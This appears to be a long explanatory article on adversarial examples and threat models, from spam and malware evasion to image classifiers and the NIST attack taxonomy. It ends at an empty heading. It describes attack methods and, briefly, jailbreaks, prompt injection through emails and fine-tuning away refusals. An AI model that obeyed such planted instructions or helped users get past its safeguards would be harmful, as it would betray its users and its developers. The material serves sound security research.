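# Adversarial robustness as a security problem, and its place in AI safety research

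## What is an adversarial example, and why was it treated as a security problem?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning system to keep giving correct outputs when an attacker chooses its inputs to make it fail. An input designed for this purpose is called an *adversarial example*. One example is a spam email padded with words from ordinary correspondence. Another is a photograph of a panda with pixel changes that are too faint to see but lead an image classifier to label it a gibbon.

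Computer security researchers began studying adversarial examples in the early 2000s, because spammers were already sending them. Around 2013, researchers in deep learning (the branch of machine learning that trains many-layered neural networks) came across them while trying to understand what their networks had learned. The two bodies of work now share a name, and AI safety researchers have also taken up the subject. They disagree about whether its most studied form, defending image classifiers against very small changes, helps make advanced AI safer. A good part of that disagreement exists because the two original groups used much the same mathematics but had quite different reasons for studying the problem.

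### The arithmetic of a worst case

Most of the systems in the early history are classifiers, programs that take a list of numbers and return a label. For a greyscale image, the numbers are pixel brightnesses, say from 0 for black to 1 for white. For an email, there might be one number for each word in a dictionary, 1 if the word appears and 0 if it doesn't. Developers train a classifier on labelled examples, adjusting its internal parameters to reduce the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. They then test it on fresh examples, and the share it labels correctly is its accuracy.

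Talk of small changes needs a measure of size. Write $x$ for the input and $\delta$ for the list of changes an attacker makes to it. An ℓp norm boils $\delta$ down to a single number:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p=2$ this is ordinary straight-line distance. As $p$ grows without limit, it approaches the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single entry. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 may change every pixel in an image, but none by more than 0.05.

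Take a very simple classifier that multiplies each of its 1,000 inputs by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results to get a score. A positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "dog". One cat picture scores 3, which the standard logistic formula converts into 95% confidence in "cat".

An attacker who knows the weights lowers every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.05 and raises every pixel that has a negative weight by 0.05. (This assumes no pixel is so close to black or white that the change pushes it out of range.) Each change lowers the score by only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, but the thousand changes together lower it by 5, to −2. The classifier now classifies the image as a dog with 88% confidence.

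Suppose instead that a coin flip decides, pixel by pixel, whether to add or subtract 0.05. This random change is exactly as large as the attacker's in every ℓp norm, since only the signs differ, but its effects on the score mostly cancel. The typical shift is 0.005 × √1000, or about 0.16, so the picture still scores roughly 3. To cause a misclassification, the coin flips would have to lower the score by 3, about 19 times the typical shift. The probability of that is below one in 10⁷⁸, so testing this classifier on noisy cat pictures would almost certainly never reveal the failure.

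*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general argument. With $n$ inputs, an average weight of size $m$ and an ℓ∞ budget of $\varepsilon$, the worst-case shift is $\varepsilon m n$, while a random one is on the order of $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$. The gap widens as $n$ grows, and photographs have far more than a thousand pixels.

Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how a model will perform against an attacker. It estimates how often the model errs on inputs that come from the same source as its training data and are drawn independently of each other. Goodfellow (2018) pointed out in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that an attacker breaks both assumptions. An attacker can search for inputs unlike anything in the training set, and can, after finding one mistake, send the same input repeatedly, so a model that errs on one in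 ten thousand test images can err every time the attacker uses it.

For a neural network the score is no longer a fixed weighted sum. Close to any given input, though, it behaves approximately like one, with the gradient (the list of rates at which the loss changes as each input changes) playing the part of the weights. Goodfellow and his co-authors turned this into a one-line attack, the *fast gradient sign method*:

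$$\delta = \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $y$ the correct label. The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every input value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. For a linear model, no other change of at most $\varepsilon$ per value raises the loss more. A linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s went from 1.6% errors to 99% with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, a quarter of the brightness range. A person would notice that change but could still read the digits easily. A neural network trained on all ten digits got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The change to the panda image was much smaller, with each pixel moving by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

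Two more definitions follow from this. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a model still handles correctly under attack. For small changes, the ideal version is

$$\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\, f(x+\delta)=y \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \,\big]$$

where $f(x)$ is the label the model gives. In the worked example a cat picture counts only if its score is above 5. Nobody can try every $\delta$ on a large network, so in practice researchers run some particular attack and count the survivors, and a weak attack yields a flattering figure.

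*Adversarial training* means training the model on attacks against itself. As a formula, the developer looks for parameters that solve

$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner "max" represents the attacker finding the most damaging permitted change to each example, where $L$ is again the loss. The outer "min" represents the developer choosing parameters that minimize the average loss under those changes. For a linear classifier with an ℓ∞ budget, the inner problem can be solved exactly, because the best attack always lowers the correct answer's score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. In the example that is 0.05 × 100 = 5, so training behaves as if every correct answer's score were 5 points lower. For a neural network, the developer has to approximate the solution to the inner problem.

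Goodfellow and colleagues approximated it with their own one-step attack. The digit network's error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and its error on ordinary test images fell slightly too. As a control, they trained the same kind of network with random noise of the same size, and it still misclassified 86% to 90% of the adversarial examples. Random noise has, on average, no alignment with the direction that causes the errors, so training on it gives almost no protection against the attack. The 17.9% measures resistance only to the one-step attack used in training, not general safety, and the network's average confidence when it misclassified such an image was still 81%.

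### From spam filters to malware detectors

Adversarial examples do not require neural networks, and the security researchers who first studied them were not thinking of neural networks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field by two of its participants, puts the start in 2004, with work on spam.

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) criticised essentially all data-mining methods for assuming that the data was independent of the data miner. Spam did not fit that assumption, because spammers adapted to the filters. Filters had worked well until spammers learned to insert innocent words and break up incriminating ones, and spammers answered each repair with a new trick. The standard filter of the time, naive Bayes, gives each word a number for how strongly it suggests spam and adds the numbers up. This makes it a linear classifier, so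 the arithmetic of the cat picture applies to it directly. The spammer lowers a message's spam score by adding the words that count most strongly against spam.

Dalvi and his co-authors modelled this as a game in which the spammer gained 20 points for each spam message that got through and lost one point for each word he added, so he would add at most 20 words. They tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages as originally written, and all 481 once the spammer could add words. They then built a filter that calculated the spammer's best disguise and checked whether each incoming message might be disguised spam. It missed 93 spam messages and had no false alarms.

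The experiment's assumptions explain much of this strong recovery. Each side knew the other's costs, and the spammer planned his additions against the old filter, unaware that it had been replaced. When Dalvi and colleagues ran further rounds, the filter's performance alternated between two levels as the spammer's preferred words stopped working and then started working again. When the spammer could replace words with synonyms instead of adding new ones, even the filter designed to anticipate him missed 164 spam messages.

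Two years later, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues at Berkeley generalised this worry in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006). Their running example was a system that watches network traffic for intrusions. They classified the possible attacks on it by whether the attacker tampers with training or only with later inputs, how specific the target is, and what kind of harm the attacker wants. They traced the vulnerability to the assumption of *stationarity*, that future data will follow the same distribution as the training data. Following security engineering practice, they assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. They described the defences they listed as speculative.

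By 2010, this community knew that linear classifiers were easy to evade, and some hoped that nonlinear ones would do better. Biggio and Roli recount how the security researchers Šrndić and Laskov built a nonlinear detector for malicious PDF files, attacked it as hard as they could think to, and got only 0.025% of malicious files past it. They wrongly guessed that the nonlinearity protected it. Their attack was suited to linear classifiers, and nobody had yet built an attack for this kind of nonlinear classifier.

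Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first published in 2013, built it, with Šrndić and Laskov among the co-authors. Let $g(x)$ be the detector's score for malice and $x^0$ the original malicious file. The attacker solves

$$\min_x \ g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}$$

by following the gradient of $g$ downhill, where $d$ measures how much he has had to change. The limit $d_{\max}$ stands for effort or cost. In the PDF case it was the number of keywords he adds to the file, because adding is easy and removing anything tends to break the document. Against a linear detector, five to ten additions were almost always enough. An attacker without access to the detector, who trained an imitation of it on just 100 sample files, did only slightly worse. Neural networks at first seemed to hold out, since their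 scores were flat over wide regions and the downhill search had nothing to follow. Once the researchers added a term that pulled the search towards files resembling legitimate ones, it got going again.

The attacker in this formulation keeps lowering the file's score even after it evades detection, as far as his budget for changes allows, because a defender could catch a file that only just evaded detection by adjusting the threshold slightly. The same paper also shows a handwritten 3 altered so that the classifier labels it a 7, but only to illustrate the malware result visually.

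### The image classifiers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had no attacker in view at all. Half of their paper concerns a different puzzle, whether single units inside a network stand for anything in particular. The other half asks how stable a network's answers are close to an image it gets right. Everyone took for granted that a change too small to see could not alter the label, and they tested this by searching for the smallest change that did:

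$$\min_r \ \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l$$

where $l$ is any wrong label they cared to pick. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected the search to turn up visible changes to the object or its background, which would have shown what the network was relying on. What came back looked identical to the original. A well-known photograph classifier labelled a whole column of such images "ostrich".

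"Intriguing properties of neural networks" measured the contrast between worst-case and random changes that the linear example shows, and named the altered images "adversarial examples", the term still used today. On handwritten digits, worst-case changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 cut a network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left accuracy at 51%, even though it made the digits hard for a person to read. The adversarial images also often fooled networks other than the one they were built for, a result that would have caught a security researcher's attention. Examples built for one digit network caused 20.3% errors in a second, smaller one, while larger random noise caused none. Some even fooled networks trained on separate data. The paper concluded that the way networks learn leaves them with "intrinsic blind spots", and proposed adding the examples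 to the training data to improve learning.

Szegedy and colleagues' formula swaps the goal and the constraint of the malware formula. Biggio and colleagues set a limit on how much the input could change and looked for the most convincing failure within it, whereas Szegedy and colleagues fixed the failure and looked for the smallest change that produced it. Finding the smallest change is useful for measuring how sensitive a function is, but a criminal who can make larger changes has little reason to look for it.

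The 2014 follow-up also limited the size of the changes, but for a different reason. Digital images usually discard any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not respond to differences below that. More generally, if a change is small enough, the correct label stays the same. A computer can therefore label slightly altered images by copying the original labels, whereas somebody would have to pay people to label arbitrary new ones. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that the 2014 paper had intended these examples as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, in the hope that its solution would carry over to harder ones. This is a recollection from four years later, and the 2014 paper does not use the phrase. But Goodfellow co-wrote both papers, and he gave the same account in a lecture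 that year. By his account, the size limit should be as *large* as possible while still preserving the label, and making the changes invisible was never the aim.

### One name for two problems

Before about 2013, as Goodfellow observed, image classifiers made so many ordinary mistakes that engineered ones were of little interest. Once networks began to match people on standard tests and companies put them into products, an easy way to make them fail looked like a threat, and deep learning researchers started to describe adversarial examples as a security problem. The threat looked worse because the examples transferred between models, so an attacker could practise on his own network and then attack someone else's. Security researchers took up the subject too. In *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) explained it to a general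 computer science audience with the example of a stop sign that a car might mistake for a yield sign. They attributed the problem to the assumption, common in machine learning, that the environment is benign, much as the Berkeley group had twelve years before.

The merger was uneven, however. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on the subject in two years, many of which dated the field to 2014 and rediscovered things the spam and malware researchers already knew. The new papers took the vocabulary of attack and defence from security but the rules from the toy problem. The spam work limited changes to 20 words because adding words had drawbacks for the spammer, while the image work limited pixel changes so that a computer could score the result. In a security paper, the pixel limit can look like a fact about attackers, as if they had to be subtle. Biggio and Roli call this the main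 misconception in the literature, and Gilmer and colleagues devote most of a paper to it.

Goodfellow's remedy was to change the definition. He says he coined the term while helping to write the 2013 paper, where it meant an image with an imperceptible change. In OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), a blog post he wrote with five colleagues, it means any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to make a model err. This definition doesn't require a small change, or even an original that the attacker has altered. Goodfellow gives the example of an apple he photographed inside a mesh bag, which counts because he deliberately looked for a setting that would confuse a classifier.

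He also argues that a model fails when its output differs from the correct answer, and that human perception is only a proxy for that answer because people fall for illusions too. He adds that the attacker has to intend the mistake but need not succeed. If only successful attacks counted as adversarial examples, every model's error rate on them would be 100% by definition, so measuring it would be pointless.

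Under this definition, the padded spam of 2004 and the panda of 2014 are both adversarial examples. A photograph that a model gets wrong by bad luck is not one, however odd it looks, because nobody designed it to fool the model. The definition also makes scoring harder. Without a similar original to copy the label from, someone has to decide each time what the right answer was and what the attacker could plausibly have sent. That may be one reason the older sense survives. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still opens with the panda and defines an adversarial example as the product of a small, well-crafted change to a natural example.

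## What does a threat model for a machine learning system specify?

If an adversarial example can be any input that an attacker designed to cause a failure, researchers have to decide which inputs make a fair test. A *threat model* settles this in advance by stating what the attacker wants, knows, and can do, and who moves first. Security researchers hold that a claim of robustness is meaningless without one, and an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues shows why.

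Gilmer and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit classifier that Madry and colleagues had trained to withstand any change of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Many researchers had attacked the classifier within that limit, and none had broken it. Gilmer and colleagues dropped the limit and let the attacker make any change to pixels more than two steps from a bright part of the digit. A person could still read the digits easily, but the classifier's robust accuracy was 0%. A cruder attack, which used no knowledge of the network, drew a line across the image at a random angle and typically needed six tries to cause an error. The best defence available under the 0.3 limit failed when the rules changed, so nobody can say whether a classifier is robust without describing the attacker.

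Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) complained in their survey *Adversarial Examples* that most publications neglected the threat model. They wanted anyone who claims security consequences to describe the whole scenario, including whether the attacker has an easier way to get what he wants. Gilmer and colleagues add that a threat model's rules should not decide the outcome in advance, since an attacker who can do anything always wins and the defence is trivial if he can do almost nothing. The rules also have to stop him from changing the right answer. As *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* points out, someone who paints a yield symbol over a stop sign has not fooled a classifier that then reads "yield".

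### What the attacker wants

An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A *targeted* attack needs a particular wrong answer, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat. Targeted attacks are at least as hard, because every targeted success is also an untargeted one. How much harder they are depends on the number of possible answers. If a classifier has a thousand labels, an untargeted attacker can succeed with any of 999, while a targeted attacker needs one specific label. If there are only two labels, as in a spam filter, the two kinds of attack are the same.

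Gilmer and colleagues define an attack as successful if it causes a labelling error, and they also use this definition to test the threat model. If the attacker could achieve their real goal without causing one, a study of labelling errors probably leaves out something important about the system's security.

### What the attacker knows

A *white-box* attacker has full access to the model's internals, including its parameters, and can therefore compute gradients, as the fast gradient sign method requires. A *black-box* attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Many real cases lie between the two. For example, an attacker might know which public network a company started from but not how the company modified it.

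An attacker with black-box access can learn a great deal about a model. Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier with 1,000 weights from the previous section reports its score. An attacker sends one picture, then 1,000 copies of it, each with a different pixel slightly brighter. Each change in score gives him one weight, so after 1,001 queries he knows all the weights and has become a white-box attacker. Neural networks are not that simple, but some attacks on them estimate the gradient in much the same way. Others work when the system returns only a label, by searching along the boundary between two answers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A threat model for a black-box attacker should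 therefore state how many queries he gets and what the system returns.

A threat model also specifies how the attacker's inputs reach the model. An attacker who can upload an image file controls every pixel, but one who has to put an object in front of a camera must cope with distance, lighting and the camera's processing.

Cryptographers have long assumed that an attacker knows the design of their system, a rule known as *Kerckhoffs's principle*. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, writing about military ciphers, argued that a cipher system should stay secure even if it falls into the enemy's hands, as long as the key remains secret. Designs leak through captured equipment, former employees and reverse engineering. A key can be replaced quickly, but replacing a leaked design is slow and expensive.

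For machine learning, this means assuming that the attacker knows the type of model, how the developer trained it and what defences protect it. The Berkeley group made a version of this assumption in 2006. A white-box threat model goes further than Kerckhoffs's principle by assuming that the attacker also knows the parameters, which are the closest thing most classifiers have to a key. Parameters would make a poor key, though, because an attacker can sometimes work them out from queries, or train an imitation that is good enough to practise on. Changing the parameters does not reliably help either, since adversarial examples often transfer between networks.

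Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical kind, and say the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case. White-box attacks include *adaptive attacks*, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defence. Without testing a defence against adaptive attacks, a defender can't tell whether it makes the model more robust or merely hides the model's weaknesses. Serban and colleagues describe a class of defences that try to deprive the attacker of useful gradients, and warn that adaptive attacks can defeat them.

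Comparing threat models is also a simple way to check published results. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a defence can't be more robust against the white-box attacker. Some papers nevertheless report this result, which Gilmer and colleagues call *hardness inversion* and treat as a sign of an incomplete evaluation. For instance, the white-box attack may have got stuck partway through its search.

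Kerckhoffs's pessimism is in some tension with the demand for realistic attackers. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a social media site which bans people the first time they upload a prohibited picture might reasonably assume an attacker with few queries and incomplete knowledge. One way to reconcile pessimism with realism is to ask what enforces each limit. The ban limits queries, at least until the attacker opens more accounts, but nothing enforces the limit on knowledge if the site only hopes that nobody will find out how the detector works.

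### What the attacker may send

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they are free to submit, which they call the *action space*. They begin by asking whether the attacker has a *starting point*, an existing input that he must modify, and whether he chose it himself. This gives five cases:

- *Indistinguishable perturbation.* The attacker receives an input he did not choose, and a person must be unable to detect any change he makes to it.
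- *Content-preserving perturbation.* He again receives an input he did not choose, but he may change it as drastically and visibly as he likes, as long as the content survives. A photograph of a particular person must still clearly show that person.
- *Non-suspicious input.* He may send anything at all, provided it would look or sound genuine to a person.
- *Content-constrained input.* He may send anything that carries a certain content or payload. It might have to be a picture of some cat, though no particular cat, or a program that still does its damage when it runs.
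- *Unconstrained input.* He may send anything.

The small-perturbation work described in the previous section fits best under the first heading, although Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling real attack in which the altered input had to be indistinguishable from the original.

Which case applies depends largely on the people around the system. Suppose a group of banned people want to get one member past face-recognition cameras into a restricted area. If guards are watching for odd behaviour, the disguise must look like an ordinary, mostly uncovered face, which makes it a non-suspicious input. Without guards, the attacker is unconstrained. A hidden command to a voice assistant likewise has to sound innocent only if someone is in the room to hear it, and even then the attack fails if the assistant confirms the order aloud.

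People can also be on the attacker's side. Viewers of a pirated film put up with odd cropping because they want to see the film. When someone posts an intimate picture to humiliate a person, the audience neither helps the attacker nor guards against him, but the attack fails if the victim is no longer recognisable.

The action space also affects what can be measured. If the attacker starts from a given input, robust accuracy is defined as it was for small changes, except that the model must be right on every input the attacker can reach from there. A content-preserving attacker can reach any input that still shows the same thing, a far larger set than the inputs within distance $\varepsilon$. Deciding which inputs belong to that set takes human judgement, so the experiment with the digits used a crude rule about background pixels instead.

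A spammer writing from scratch has no starting message, so there is no set of starting messages over which to average his success rate. He needs only one permitted message that the filter accepts, and almost any imperfect filter will accept at least one. The useful measures are how much effort he needs to find such a message and how long it keeps working.

### Who moves first, and does the game repeat?

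Dalvi and colleagues' improved spam filter did so well largely because it moved second, after the spammer had committed himself to a disguise. A made-up case shows how large this advantage can be. Suppose that ten different lists of telltale words would each identify a spammer's messages, that the filter can check only one list, and that the spammer can disguise only one. If the spammer has to commit first, the filter checks one of the other nine lists and catches everything. If the filter commits first and the spammer learns its choice, he disguises that list and everything gets through. In symbols, with $L(f,a)$ for the share of attacks that succeed when the defender uses model $f$ and the attacker uses method $a$,

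$$\max_a \min_f L(f,a) \ \le \ \min_f \max_a L(f,a)$$

The attacker commits first and the defender responds on the left side of the inequality, while the defender commits first on the right side. The inequality always holds, so moving second never hurts a player who can see the other's move. In the example, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1, which is the widest gap possible.

A secret random choice can serve as Kerckhoffs's key and recover part of the difference. If the filter picks a list at random for each message, a spammer who knows the whole design but not which list was picked gets through one time in ten.

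Gilmer and colleagues argue that an attack method that doesn't depend on the defender's model, however elaborate, produces inputs from a fixed distribution. The defender can collect a sample of these inputs and train on it, which is the kind of learning that machine learning does well. This argument doesn't apply to the fast gradient sign method, because that method uses the gradient of the defender's model. When the defender retrains, the gradient changes, and so do the inputs that the attack produces.

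Confusion over this point wasted some of the field's effort. Several groups proposed detectors to pick out adversarial images by their statistical traces. The security researchers Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner then showed how to bypass ten such methods. Gilmer and colleagues think clearer rules might have avoided this cycle of proposing and breaking defenses. A detector that fails against an attacker who has studied it may still catch one who committed to a method beforehand. Carlini and Wagner did not discuss whether the detectors they broke would be useful against the second kind of attacker.

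Biggio, Fumera and Roli had already named the two roles. A *reactive* defence adapts to attacks the defender has seen, whereas a *proactive* defence has to anticipate attacks nobody has made yet. Most papers on small perturbations implicitly claim to offer a proactive defence, which is much harder to achieve.

Reactive defence requires a repeated game. An email provider that lets a new kind of spam through on Monday can retrain its filter by Tuesday, and the spammer then has to find a new trick. Gilmer and colleagues praise a filter by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley that was built to recognise deliberately misspelled spam words. It still made errors in the worst case, but it made practical sense because spammers commonly used such misspellings at the time. The defender must also be able to tolerate losing the early rounds, which is true of spam but would be a bad assumption wherever one successful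 attack does irreversible harm.

### Four attackers compared

The same headings can describe quite different attackers:

| Case | Goal | Knowledge | Action space | Order and repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirated streaming of a boxing match | Untargeted: avoid recognition as the protected broadcast | Usually black-box | Content-preserving perturbation | Platform moves first; a new round with each event |
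| Email spam | Untargeted: get past the filter | Usually black-box, with many attempts | Content-constrained input | The two sides alternate indefinitely |
| Stolen phone with face unlock | Targeted: pass as the owner | Black-box, with few attempts on the stolen phone | Unconstrained input | Manufacturer moves first; one success is enough |
| Language model asked for prohibited help | Targeted: obtain the help | Black-box for a hosted model; white-box if its parameters are public | Unconstrained input | Developer moves first, then patches while users adapt |

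Someone who pirates a live boxing match can't choose what to show, because his customers want that night's fight. But they will accept a cropped picture, a thick border or a recording of a television screen, so he can alter the video heavily. Time also matters, because he succeeds if the platform takes the whole evening to recognise the stream.

A spammer has more freedom because he can write his message from scratch, but the advertisement still has to reach the reader. Some spammers put it in an image designed to defeat automatic text recognition. There is no original "clean" image to measure a distance from.

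The phone thief's input only has to unlock the phone. It doesn't have to carry a payload or deceive a person, so he can hold up a mask, a printed photograph or anything else he can make. Gilmer and colleagues treat the need to build a physical object as a separate constraint, so they still class his inputs as unconstrained. He can also buy the same model of phone and practise on it at home, which illustrates why Kerckhoffs's principle applies.

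Their paper does not cover the language model, so the last row extends their scheme. A user can type whatever he likes, in any language or code, over as many messages as the service allows. One could argue for "content-constrained" instead, because the messages must somehow convey what he is after. The firmer constraint is on the model's reply, which has to contain help he can use, and this makes the attacker unusually hard to bound.

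### The NIST taxonomy

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, AI 100-2, is voluntary guidance intended to give security and machine learning specialists a common vocabulary. The 2025 edition classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Gilmer and colleagues consider only inputs to a finished model, but the NIST taxonomy also covers *poisoning*, in which the attacker corrupts the training data or the model itself.

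For predictive systems such as classifiers, the taxonomy lists three broad attacker goals, all familiar from computer security. An attacker may want to stop a system from serving its users (availability), make it give wrong outputs (integrity), or extract private information from it (privacy). Most of the adversarial examples described so far attack integrity. An input that ties up a system's computing resources attacks availability, even if it causes no wrong answers.

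Attackers of *generative* systems, which produce text, images or other content, may have a fourth goal, *misuse enablement*, which means getting around restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use. A *jailbreak*, an input that gets a language model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent, belongs in this category. "Labelling error" does not describe this failure very well, because the reply may be accurate, and accuracy makes it worse from the developer's point of view.

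The taxonomy also distinguishes attacks by the user, called *direct prompting attacks*, from attacks by a third party. In an *indirect prompt injection*, a third party plants instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the user is often the victim. The taxonomy calls the power to alter such material *resource control*, and an attacker can have it without ever querying the model. Vassilev and colleagues trace these injections to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. When someone asks an assistant to summarise an email, the model receives the email's text along with the request, and if that text includes an order to forward private messages to a stranger, the model may carry it out. Databases have had a similar flaw for decades, in which text typed into a form runs as a command.

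*Model control*, the ability to modify the model, is another capability. If a developer publishes a model's parameters or lets customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), an attacker may be able to train away its refusals. The attacker then doesn't need an input crafted to get past them, so the original model's robustness to such inputs can become irrelevant.

The NIST scheme is less detailed than Gilmer and colleagues' in two respects. First, its categories cover which parts of a system the attacker controls, but it has no equivalent of their five action spaces, which classify attacks by what the attacker's input must still look like or accomplish. It also still describes the adversarial examples used against predictive systems as similar to an original sample. Second, it does not include the order of moves as a dimension, although some of the defences it lists, such as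 monitoring users and banning those who appear malicious, are reactive. Specifying a test in full would require both schemes.

For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues found that existing defences did not fully protect against prompt injection. They suggest that designers assume some attacks will succeed and limit the damage, for example by using several models with different permissions, or by letting a model reach untrusted material only through a narrow, well-defined interface. The threat model then covers both the inputs that make a model fail and what an attacker can do with the system afterwards.

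The question matters most for *agents*, systems in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools such as a web browser. The 2025 edition has a short section on agents and describes security research on them as in its early stages. NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition in November, which focuses on attacks on agents and gives them their own index. The draft is open for comment until December 18. It uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the 2025 edition has "AI".

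## Do real attackers need imperceptible changes?

The pirate, the spammer and the phone thief all face limits on what they can send, but none of those limits resembles a cap on how much each pixel may change. Gilmer and colleagues criticised the field on these grounds. They surveyed more than fifty papers proposing defences and found that nearly all used the same "standard rules", under which the attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data, may change it by at most $\varepsilon$ in some ℓp norm, and wins if the model then answers wrongly. Many of these papers described such attacks as a serious security problem. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need the changed input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case.

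They accept that subtlety can help. An attacker whose change goes unnoticed can deny it more easily and may be able to use it for longer. But if an invisible change fails, the attacker can try a visible one or start from a different input, and a defence against invisible changes does not prevent either.

The ℓp norm is also a poor measure of whether people will notice a change. Hardly anyone will notice if a photograph is shifted sideways by one pixel, but for most photographs the shift is a large change in every ℓp norm. Two altered copies can also be equally far from the original in the ℓ2 norm even though one looks almost untouched and the other is obviously damaged.

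The criticism applies only to papers that claim a security benefit. It exempts the older spam and malware research, which gave reasons for its limits, and people who study small changes to learn how networks work. Serban and colleagues argued that a machine cannot tell a slightly altered input from a heavily altered one, so the two have the same consequences for its security. On that view, invisible changes are a real threat, but no more serious than visible ones.

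### Stop signs, malware and faces

The most common motivating example is a stop sign that an attacker alters so that a self-driving car fails to recognise it. Researchers have made such signs with stickers, but the stickers were easy to see. Gilmer and colleagues point out that someone who wanted cars to crash could instead put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it over. Knocking it over requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow down in the wind. Designers of self-driving cars therefore have to handle missing signs, as well as road signs printed on pedestrians' shirts, even if the classifier resists small changes.

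This argument is about effort and doesn't show that the sticker attack is impossible. A doctored sign is also harder for the police or the road authority to spot and fix than a fallen one. Gilmer and colleagues concede that subtlety can have this sort of advantage, but they doubt that it would outweigh the effort, particularly since a doctored sign may not fool the network in the actual car.

Malware authors do try to evade detectors, but two of the defence papers assumed that they start from a randomly chosen malicious file and alter only a few entries in the detector's list of features. Gilmer and colleagues find this implausible, because malware authors write their own programs and can make any change that keeps them working. Sophisticated authors already encrypt the harmful part and randomise the code that decrypts it. Companies still find imperfect detectors useful, for instance against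 known families of malware from unsophisticated authors, or for sending suspicious files to the right human analyst.

For face recognition, the literature cites a pair of printed glasses that made a system mistake the wearer for someone else. If a guard at the checkpoint also compares faces, the attacker has to fool both the guard and the system, and a good prosthetic disguise would do that. If the guard doesn't compare faces, the attacker only has to avoid looking suspicious to him. In both cases, nobody at the checkpoint has seen the attacker's undisguised face, so he gains nothing by staying close to it.

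A doctored licence plate comes closer to the standard rules, because a driver wants his plate to look normal in case the police stop him. But if the camera misreads the plate, a human reviewer will probably see the photograph and can read it correctly. Mud, or a clear spray that makes the plate overexposed in photographs, prevents both the camera and the reviewer from reading it.

### An attack that changes nothing

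Gilmer and colleagues suggest a quick check on any set of rules, which is to ask how an attacker would fare if he altered nothing at all. In the *test-set attack* he submits ordinary inputs and waits for the model to make an ordinary mistake. If the model errs on a share $e$ of such inputs, his chance of at least one success in $k$ independent tries is

$$1-(1-e)^k$$

and he needs $1/e$ tries on average. Against a model with a 5% error rate, that is 20 tries, and he has a 64% chance of succeeding within the first 20.

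Every defence in the survey was open to this attack, because each made some errors on its ordinary test set. Many of the defences also raised that error rate. If a defence takes it from 5% to 10%, the attacker needs an average of 10 tries instead of 20, even if the defended model does better against small worst-case changes.

The attack requires that the attacker can try again after a failure and doesn't much care which error he gets. A phone thief needs one particular error, and a site that bans people after one bad upload allows few retries. Where failed attempts carry no penalty, though, people with no expertise do well. Gilmer and colleagues collected pictures that Twitter users had posted of their successes in fooling "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a photograph contains a hot dog. These included a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

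*An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a post on the software blog Modern Descartes, concluded that the first threat to plan for is "an army of internet trolls" trying silly things. It cites an experiment in which researchers shifted and rotated each image in ten random ways and kept the worst result. That alone lowered accuracy by 28% on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in a thousand categories.

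Simple guessing also beat the handwritten-digit classifier from the previous section. Random lines fooled it after a median of six queries, and background changes defeated it completely. The experiment represented the intimate-picture case, in which the victim has to stay recognisable.

Raising the limit of 0.3 per pixel would not have made the classifier robust to the background changes. They were so large, in every ℓp norm, that any ball around a digit that was large enough to include them would also contain images of other digits. A classifier that gave the same answer throughout such a ball around a 3 would label some real 7s as 3s. Gilmer and colleagues expected the failure, because Madry and colleagues did not design their classifier for such changes.

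### How often must attackers come?

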